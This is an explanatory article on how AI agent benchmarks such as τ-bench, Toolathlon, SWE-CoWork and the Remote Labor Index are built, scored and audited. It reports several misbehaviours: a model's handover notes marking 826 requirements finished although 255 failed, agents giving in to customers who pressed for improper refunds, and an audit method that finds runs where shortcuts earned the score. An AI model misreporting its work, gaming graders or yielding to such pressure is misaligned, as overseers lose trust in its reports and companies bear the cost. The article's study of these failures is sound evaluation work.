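An airline can give a booking agent functions that search flights, change reservations and issue refunds, so the agent doesn't have to click through the airline's website. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mainly tests whether a model chooses the right function and gives it the correct arguments. In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's written rules. Toolathlon's tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls, usually across several applications.

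### Choosing a function and its arguments

Suppose a model can call `search_flights(origin, destination, date, max_stops)` or `cancel_booking(booking_id)`, and a user asks for direct flights from Boston to Chicago on 4 December. The model should call `search_flights` with `max_stops` set to 0. It could go wrong by leaving out `max_stops`, swapping the cities or writing the date in a format the function doesn't accept.

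*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes a way to grade such calls without running them. The grader converts each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares the parts with a stored answer, so spacing and the order of named arguments don't matter. The method can cover thousands of functions because nobody has to build working versions of them. But the grader accepts only the values its designers thought of. If they listed O'Hare airport for Chicago and forgot Midway, a sensible search for flights to Midway would fail.

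Some BFCL requests need several calls, and others need none. For example, if a user asks for a hotel and the model has only the two functions above, it should recognise that neither can help.

Leading models did very well on single calls, according to the BFCL paper, but had more trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. The current version, V4, gives more weight to these abilities. It adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. One web search question asks for the number of games won in 2024 by the American football team from the birthplace of that year's Super Bowl halftime performer. The agent has to find the performer, Usher, then his birthplace, Dallas, and then the Cowboys' record. The stored answer is "7" or "seven".

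Most of BFCL still involves little interaction. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 needed an average of 3.8 rounds of tool calls on the multi-turn tasks from version 3. A high BFCL score is good evidence that a model can write valid calls, but not that it will make the right ones during a long conversation with a customer.

### Serving a customer under written rules

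Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent receives a policy document and functions for reading and changing a database. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In a typical airline task, a customer might want to cancel a basic economy ticket because a meeting has moved. The policy allows this only under certain conditions, such as having insurance and being ill, none of which this customer meets. The customer has instructions to keep asking for an exception. The agent should look up the reservation, explain why it can't cancel, and leave the booking alone.

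The grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. If the customer needed specific information, such as the total of a refund, the grader also checks that the agent's messages include it. It doesn't score the agent's clarity or politeness, or how long the customer had to wait.

### How an agent passes by doing nothing

In the cancellation task, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that never replies to the customer passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). On WebArena, an agent that gives up on every task scores only about 4%.

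Sierra's successor benchmark, τ²-bench, avoids the problem in its telecom tasks, where an agent that does nothing scores zero. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built each task around one or more faults, such as a phone stuck in airplane mode, and checked automatically that the task remained unsolved until every necessary repair had been made. But this design rules out tasks in which the agent should refuse, and refusing improper requests is an important part of customer service.

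A designer who wants to keep tasks where the agent should refuse could write them in pairs. For example, the agent should refuse to cancel a reservation when the customer has no insurance, but cancel it when the customer has insurance and a medical reason. If the agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, always refusing earns nothing. The grader could also check that the agent looks up the reservation and gives the customer the right reason. τ²-bench supports both checks, though an agent may fail the function-call check if it reaches the right decision another way. Evaluators could at least publish the score of an agent that does nothing beside the others.

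### Solving a task every time

Sierra also introduced the metric pass^k with τ-bench. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks.

Two agents can have the same pass@1 score of 0.60 but different pass^4 scores. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 0.60. If the other has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^4 is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

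Evaluators don't know an agent's true chance on each task, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates. For example, if an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 15 ways to choose four successful runs and 70 ways to choose any four, which gives 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 0.32, and on average that shortcut overstates pass^k.

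For customer service, pass^k is usually more informative. If requests come in the same proportions as the tasks, both agents will fail 400 of every 1,000 customers. But the airline can let the first agent handle the kinds of request it always gets right and send the rest to its staff. The second agent might fail on any request, so someone would have to check all its work. The airline also needs the results for each task, because pass^k doesn't show which requests an agent can safely handle. Consistency matters less to a programmer who can test an agent's code and ask for another attempt.

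The early airline leaderboard for *τ-bench* shows how quickly scores fell when agents had to succeed at the same task repeatedly. The bottom row has been added to the leaderboard and follows from the 38% figure, because an agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
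| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Agent that does nothing | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

If Claude's chance of success had been 46% on every task, its pass^4 would have been 4.5%. Its actual score was five times that, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The idle agent would have ranked first on pass^k for every k above 1. pass^k can't correct for a grader that passes the wrong behaviour, and it further favours an agent that passes for the same bad reason every time.

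Because a language model also plays the customer, the customer's behaviour varies between runs too. Some of the fall from pass^1 to pass^4 may therefore come from the simulated customer rather than the agent.

### What the trajectories showed

Low pass^k scores can also come from faulty tasks. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline-task trajectories of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, since a wrong stored answer could explain either pattern. Without knowing the grade, two judge models then read the policy, the trajectory and the stored answer and decided whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked each task by hand.

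They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the stored answer contradicted the policy. Some required the agent to cancel a flight that the rules said it couldn't cancel.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. In one, the customer was supposed to ask for a certificate but cancelled instead.
- Eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the function for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

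Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original benchmark had understated it by nearly half. The agents had almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row, so removing those tasks cut the total from 50 to 25 but hardly changed the average number passed all five times, which went from 10.4 to 10.

An audit that starts from tasks agents fail can find too many faults, but an independent check supports this one. Kirgis and colleagues' list includes 20 of the 24 airline tasks that researchers at Amazon had flagged. The judge models were much less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, so relying on them alone would have meant discarding about two thirds of the benchmark.

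The judges considered only failed runs, so this audit, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, was unlikely to find runs that the grader had wrongly passed. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. If the agent only has to refuse, an agent that does nothing also passes. The corrected score of 40.0% is a better estimate than 20.8%, but it may still include some wrongly passed runs.

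Kirgis and colleagues also had a judge model search runs of those 13 tasks for cases in which the customer talked the agent into an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The grader marks these cases as failures, but it gives the same mark to an agent that wrongly denies a refund. The difference would matter to a real airline, because a customer who is wrongly denied a refund is annoyed but can complain and get the money later, whereas giving in costs the airline money and may lead customers who hear about it to try the same thing.

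Only some of τ-bench's simulated customers are told to be persistent, so the usual score may overstate how well an agent would do with real customers, who can learn from one another that persistence works. The evidence for how particular models rank is thin because it comes from 13 tasks and a judge model, but reading trajectories for serious mistakes is useful with any number of tasks.

### Telling the customer which button to press

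In the original τ-bench, the customer can only talk to the agent. τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose customers can also operate a simulated phone. A travelling customer might report that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to ask for the phone's status, interpret the reply and explain what to do. The grader checks at the end whether the connection works.

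Barres and colleagues combined small faults into 2,285 possible tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. In 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of them on the first attempt, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%.

The researchers also let agents operate the phone themselves, to find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with a customer. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher, so the agents could work out many repairs that they failed to guide someone else through. Mistakes by the simulated customer explain at most part of the gap, since critical mistakes occurred at a rate of 6%.

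Newer models do much better on the older tasks. On 29 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* ranking with 79.9%. OpenRouter now uses the benchmark to detect problems with the companies hosting models, rather than to measure what models can do. It wants a test on which most models do reasonably well, so that a low score points to a problem with the host.

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, with more than 75 task fixes. The maintainers drew on Amazon's audit to remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions and repair impossible tasks.

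The new version also includes a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. To handle a disputed card payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of these tasks. When the agent received exactly the documents it needed, success rose to only 40%, so most failures didn't come from the search alone. An agent that does well with a short airline policy may do much worse at a company with hundreds of pages of rules.

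### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated customer lets evaluators repeat the same situation hundreds of times at little cost, but its mistakes lower the agent's score. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in the retail tasks, including 12% critical errors. In telecom, the rates were 16% and 6%. They attribute the lower telecom rates to the customer's phone, because its settings determine what the customer can report and leave the model playing the customer less to make up.

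This control makes the test fairer but the customer less realistic. The telecom customer uses the phone only when the agent asks, and the phone always returns a readable result. A real customer might press the wrong button, claim to have restarted the phone without doing so, or change three settings before calling. Barres and colleagues made some simulated customers more realistic by giving them little technical knowledge. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) goes further by varying the customer's expertise and personality and letting them add demands partway through. Even so, a designer chose these behaviours and a language model acted them out.

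Speech also makes a large difference. Sierra tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on τ-bench's tasks. The agents completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, and 26 to 38% with accents, background noise, interruptions and poor connections. Text agents completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Many calls failed near the start because the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't confirm who was calling. Scores from typed conversations are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will handle phone calls.

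The simulated customer's faults lower an agent's score, while its patience and clear writing probably raise it. Nobody can tell from the simulation alone which effect is larger. An airline could find out by running the agent on a sample of real conversations, with staff approving each action before it takes effect, and comparing the results with the agent's τ-bench score.

### Accuracy improved more than consistency

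In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had also become more dependable as they improved over two years. They used 12 measures based on four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar results, actions and costs each time | Five runs of every task |
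| Robustness | Performance under changed conditions | Reworded instructions, tool failures, altered data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how seriously | A judge model read the trajectories |

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks that remained after Amazon's audit and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files. Accuracy rose substantially across these releases. Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

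Consistency of results improved little. For each task, the researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none gets 1. One that succeeds in four gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04. Consistent failure therefore counts as much as consistent success, which keeps the measure separate from accuracy but means that a less accurate agent can score higher. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, while one with 80.8% accuracy has 0.65.

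The measure also makes some progress look like decline. If a model that always failed a task starts solving it in three runs out of five, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. When consistency stays flat while accuracy rises, part of the reason may be that models now sometimes solve tasks they used to always fail. Rabanser and colleagues are right that accuracy doesn't guarantee dependable behaviour, but pass^k is a better guide than their consistency measure for a company choosing an agent, because it improves only when success becomes more repeatable.

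Their other measures provide information that pass^k doesn't. Most models coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its fields in a different order, but many were sensitive to the wording of a request. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should have the same effect, and a customer can't know which works better. Recent models broke fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation on τ-bench. They also estimated their overall success rate more accurately. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying their wrong answers, and a company needs that information to decide which cases a person should review.

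Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, which limits what their results can show about agents in general. The airline results come from only 26 tasks. The researchers also used the least random output setting where the models allowed it, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### Long tasks across many applications

Toolathlon, short for Tool Decathlon, has 108 tasks that draw on 32 applications and 604 tools. The applications include calendars, spreadsheets, online shops and company databases. Most of the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

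In one task, the agent grades programming homework. It has to find the students' submissions in an email inbox, download and run each Python file, and enter the grades in Canvas, a course-management system. Correct files get 10 points and the rest get 0. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest file counts, so an agent that stops at the first email will enter the wrong grade for a student who sent a working program and then a broken one.

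Like τ-bench, Toolathlon checks the final state of the applications, using a script written for each task, but most of its software is real. Li and colleagues run their own copies of programs such as Canvas and an email server so that they can reset them after each attempt, and they fill these copies with realistic data. For facts that change, such as Nvidia's shareholders, the script can look up the current answer when it grades the task, so it doesn't rely on a stored answer that may be out of date. The task still breaks if the source disappears.

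Toolathlon's instructions are deliberately vague, like requests from a busy colleague. In a recruitment task, the user asks the agent to add candidates to a table without specifying the format, and the agent has to infer it from the existing rows. It is fair to grade an agent on an unstated requirement if the agent can discover it in the environment, so Toolathlon partly avoids the problem that made SWE-bench Pro's instructions so long.

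When Li and colleagues released Toolathlon in October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks, averaging 20.2 turns. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 61.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 59.9%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by Agentpedia. Their scores differ by about two tasks, far too small a gap to rank them, but Fable 5 averaged 19.8 turns and Opus 4.8 averaged 24.5.

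Models that write single calls almost perfectly can still fail many of these tasks because each turn is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes 20 turns and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 95% of turns right would complete 36% of such tasks, and one that gets 98% right would complete 67%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so an agent with a given completion rate may get fewer turns right than this calculation implies. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested had difficulty keeping track of long histories and tool errors.

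Toolathlon now also has a Toolathlon-Verified task list, which EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper* takes from the benchmark's official code. Neither version is a sample of everyday office work. Computer science researchers and senior undergraduates chose and built the original tasks, and although they took some from real websites, they favoured tasks that involve several applications.

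## Workplace tasks: simulated companies, professional work and paid projects

Toolathlon gives agents realistic office software, but no colleagues to question and no client who might reject the result. Workplace benchmarks try to add these. In *SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent joins a simulated software company and has to find out from its staff what to build. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has AI models produce the kinds of documents and files that professionals make, and experts compare the results with human work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and tests whether a client would accept what they deliver.

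| | SWE-CoWork | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | 101 open-source projects | Typical work from 44 occupations, written up by professionals | 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers |
| What the agent gets | A note of about 200 words, company records and 26 colleagues | A complete brief | A complete brief and the input files |
| Grader | Hidden tests | Experts | Three trained reviewers per project |
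| Main cost | Up to eight hours of running time per assignment | Professionals' time | About 137 hours of reviewing per agent |

### Asking 26 colleagues what to build

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early simulated company, imitates the internal websites and data of a small software firm. Its tasks involve browsing, programming and messaging coworkers. Agents earn points for checkpoints along the way, so one that gets halfway through a task might receive two points out of four. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks, mostly the simpler ones.

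SWE-CoWork's reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, while those in SWE-bench Pro change about 107 lines in four files. SWE-CoWork scatters the requirements across a project board, documents, old chats and the memories of about six colleagues. The agent has to collect them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

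Suppose the opening note asks for a way to export invoices. An old document gives the file size limit as 10 megabytes, but one colleague knows that the tax office rejects files above 5. An agent that never asks this colleague may get only the size limit wrong, pass most of the tests and still fail the assignment.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for the new features but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. The completion rates are much lower because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. If each test had an independent 63% chance of passing, an agent would complete about 10% of assignments with five tests and about 6% of those with six. Real failures cluster because one missed requirement can fail several tests, so the completion rate can be near 8% even if assignments have many more tests.

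Lei and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start. It then passed almost 79% of the tests but still completed 8 of the 101 assignments. By the same arithmetic, a model with a 79% chance of passing each test would complete fewer than 8% of assignments that had 11 independent tests. The experiment may also have missed a small improvement, because 8 completions out of 101 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%.

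Faulty tests may have caused some of the failures. Under all-or-nothing grading, a single bad test can fail an assignment, however good the rest of the work is. If 2% of tests wrongly rejected correct code, only 36% of assignments with 50 tests would have no such test. OpenAI found many overly strict tests in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so the 8% figure could be too low.

The trajectories show that the agents also made many real mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but learned only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues knew. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement that the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned under 2% of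 what its colleagues knew.

A manager would probably worry most about the handover notes, in which Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, although 255 of them failed their tests. An agent that does 63% of a job can save its team a lot of work if it accurately reports which parts it has done. But when nearly a third of the items marked finished are wrong, somebody has to check all of them.

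OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the colleagues, and Cornelißen points out that the study doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares how these benchmarks control their simulated people, such as by limiting when they act and what they can see. In SWE-CoWork, for instance, simulated colleagues answer a question only if it gives them enough context. A real colleague might guess what the agent meant, or answer confidently and be wrong.

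The best models can do fairly well in a simulated company even when grading is strict. In December 2026, *ORGWorld* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. An agent passes a day only if it meets all its responsibilities and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, while 13 models passed fewer than 20%.

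The two leading models on SWE-CoWork were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so Fable 5.2's greater ability may explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ, since running company procedures for a day doesn't require writing thousands of lines of new code. A manager who saw only one of these benchmarks could form a very high or very low opinion of AI coworkers, depending on which one.

### Which mistakes stronger models still make

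In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in such failures. Their employer, Surge AI, built a simulated online shop for computer parts and had people with customer-support experience write 150 tasks for it. A model judged the results using detailed criteria written by people. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

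The researchers sorted the failures into five levels:

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Using tools | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID number |
| Planning | Two models searched for orders by product name without first looking up the product's ID |
| Adapting | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the brand, which the database spelled "VortexLabs" |
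| Staying grounded | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| Common sense | GPT-5 didn't classify a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived |

Weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two, partly because of the order in which an agent works. An agent that can't find a customer's ticket never gets the chance to misread it, so a weak model's common sense hardly affects its results. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the levels overlap and that models don't master them strictly in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the better models, invented a customer's email address and then recovered by searching another way.

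The ordering is useful for diagnosing failures, but it may depend on task length. Ritchie and colleagues call common sense the main bottleneck for the best models. In SWE-CoWork, however, a newer model often knew what it had to do but lost track of it, or never followed up with a colleague who had asked for more time. Those are closer to failures of planning and groundedness, which seldom show up in support requests that take only a few steps.

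### What it means to win against a professional

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that the best models were approaching these experts in the quality of their work. It also published 220 of the tasks with an automated grading service, which is much cheaper than hiring experts to grade but has the usual problems of a model judge.

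The main measure in such a comparison is the win rate, the share of tasks on which experts prefer the model's work. Suppose they prefer the model's work on 30 of 100 tasks, prefer the professional's on 50, and call 20 ties. The win rate is 30%, the rate of wins and ties combined is 50%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 40%. A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

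A win rate of 50% means that experts like the two sets of work about equally. It doesn't mean that the model can do half of the job, or that half of its work is fit to use. The win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing work is. A financial report that loses because of an ugly chart counts the same as one that loses because it doubled the company's tax bill, though a client would accept the first.

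Giving the model a complete brief also removes part of the job. For example, a property manager may have to write to tenants about a rent increase. A benchmark would supply the tenant list, the new rents and the required format, and would grade one submission. At work, the manager might have to notice that the list is out of date, ask the owner which of two increases applies, and rewrite the letter after a lawyer objects. A model could write a better letter than the manager and still be unable to do any of these things.

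Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context. In SWE-CoWork, providing the complete requirements raised the share of passed tests by about 16 percentage points, which is a rough indication of the size of the effect in programming.

### Projects that clients had paid for

In the same month that OpenAI described models as close to experts on its GDPval benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent could complete 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Both studies compared AI work with a professional's, but on different tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while their own projects include animation, architecture, product design and video games. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken over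 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of past work for an average of $41 each. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The researchers kept 230 of the 240 projects private to prevent contamination.

Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Each review took 11.4 minutes on average, so reviewing 240 projects three times each takes about 137 hours per agent.

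Many of the early failures were obvious. Reviewers found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and some pictures of a house showed a different building from each angle. The successful projects were mostly audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

The reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence of how they would judge borderline work. Two reviewers who each accepted 3% of the submissions at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every submission that the reviewers had accepted, which guards against wrongly accepted work but not wrongly rejected work. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves and its flaws become harder to spot.

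The projects also leave out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client or working on a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They acknowledge that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the excluded work.

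### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The set of projects was probably the same as in 2025. All the published scores from both years correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed 6, and Fable 5.2 completed 99. (Mazeika and colleagues write that they used the 230 private projects for scoring, but the percentages don't fit that total.)

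Anthropic's product page does not name the scaffold or the reviewers used for the new scores, so either may differ from those used in 2025. It refers readers to the system card for its methods. In 2025 the researchers ran some models with a computer-use scaffold from Scale AI and others with OpenHands, which works through a command line. The choice affected the results, as GPT-5 completed four projects with the command line and two with the computer-use scaffold. According to the product page, Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, while the other models ran at their highest setting.

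More lenient reviewing can't plausibly explain the rise by itself. If Fable 5.2 had been no better than Manus, reviewers would have had to accept about 40% of its unacceptable work. A better scaffold could explain more of the rise, but a scaffold that helps an agent finish dozens of extra projects is real progress if buyers can use it. The exact size of the increase remains uncertain.

The comparison within Anthropic's table is more reliable than the one across years, if the same people reviewed all the models. Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so its 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is too large to be due to chance.

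### Three ways to score the same work

Suppose two agents each do ten jobs, and each job has ten requirements. Agent A meets nine requirements on every job. Agent B meets all ten on six jobs and five on each of the other four. With partial credit, A scores 90% and B scores 80%. If only finished jobs count, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. A client who compares the two versions of each job might prefer B on the six it finished. But if A missed only a footnote each time, and its work is clearer and better designed, the client might prefer A on all ten.

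Partial-credit scores can be much higher than completion rates on real benchmarks. On a legal benchmark in Anthropic's system card from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 16.91% of the tasks. A gap of this size would be expected if each task had about 21 criteria and the model missed them independently. In *ClawMark*, a test of office work that continues over several simulated days, the highest score with partial credit was 75.8, while no model fully completed more than 20.0% of the tasks.

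Which score is more informative depends on how the work will be used. A lawyer who plans to review a draft contract may find it very useful even if it meets only 92% of the criteria. The same draft could be worthless if the client signs it without a review and the missing clause is the one that limits liability. Partial credit also depends on how the designer divides up the work. Splitting one easy requirement into five raises the scores of agents that meet it, even though their work is the same.

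Human preference ratings can capture qualities that are hard to write down, but they can also hide whether any agent finished the job. The Remote Labor Index reports both an acceptance rate and an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. For the Elo rating, reviewers compare two agents' versions of a project and choose the one closer to acceptable, considering overall quality only if both are acceptable. Freelancers are set at 1,000, and a 400-point difference means ten-to-one odds that reviewers prefer the higher-rated version. These are the 2025 results, with the number of projects calculated from the published percentages.

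| Agent | Projects completed | Freelancers' price for those projects | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 411 |

These agents completed nearly the same number of projects, so one lucky success could change their order. The Elo rating uses every project, including those that no agent completed, so it can show progress much earlier. It implies that reviewers would prefer Manus to Gemini 2.5 Pro about 64% of the time. But the rating is a poor guide to how close an agent is to a person. Taken literally, it implies that Manus has about a 1 in 18 chance of matching a freelancer, more than twice its actual success rate.

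Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value of $143,991, because the ones it completed were cheaper. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more.

The choice of measure still changes the ranking of the newest models. Anthropic's table has two scores for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work, one based on written criteria and the other an Elo rating. Claude Fable 5.2 comes first on the criteria with 66.1%, and Gemini 4 Carbon (61.8%) is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2%). Opus 5.5 has the highest Elo rating at 1,800, followed by Fable 5.2 at 1,785, while Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,611. On the usual Elo scale, the 189-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini means that Opus 5.5's work would win about three quarters of their comparisons, even though it met slightly fewer of the criteria.

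## Two audits of many benchmarks at once

Most audits cover a single benchmark, as OpenAI's did with SWE-bench Verified and later with SWE-bench Pro, but two groups of researchers have each applied one method to many. Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to assess ten benchmarks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, used a method they call HackDetect to search 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks for runs in which a shortcut had produced the score. The checklist finds design flaws whether or not an agent has ever benefited from them, while HackDetect looks for flaws that affected actual runs.

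### The 43 items

Zhu and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks that eight large AI companies used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025, along with some that had won awards at conferences. They chose 17 agent benchmarks and collected the good practices in them, faults documented by other researchers, advice from fields such as software testing, and lessons from their own experience building benchmarks. They compiled these into a checklist with 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting.

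One item is that a final-state check should also cover things the agent was supposed to leave alone. Others are that designers should clear leftover data between tasks, prove that the tasks are solvable by supplying a program that solves them all automatically, and publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Another item is whether designers measure the quality of their software tests, for example by how much of the code the tests exercise. SWE-bench Verified fails this item, and a faulty patch passed the test for one of its tasks. The task was to fix a bug in how Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, fits curves to data with missing values. The patch, by an IBM agent, removed the missing values from each list of coordinates separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. It would fail on data where a single point lacked only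 one coordinate, but in the test every incomplete point lacks both.

### What the ten assessments found

Each benchmark got a point for every applicable item it satisfied. The percentages below come from the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 100% | 90% | 92% |
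| Cybench | Hacking | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| GAIA | General assistance | 100% | 60% | 54% |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 67% | 80% | 46% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50% | 80% | 54% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 50% | 100% | 31% |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | 0% | 80% | 54% |

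Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on outcome validity, seven on task validity and all ten on reporting. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance. Only GAIA published a score for anything like a trivial agent, in its case a search engine. A similar test on τ-bench would have revealed how many airline tasks an agent passes by doing nothing.

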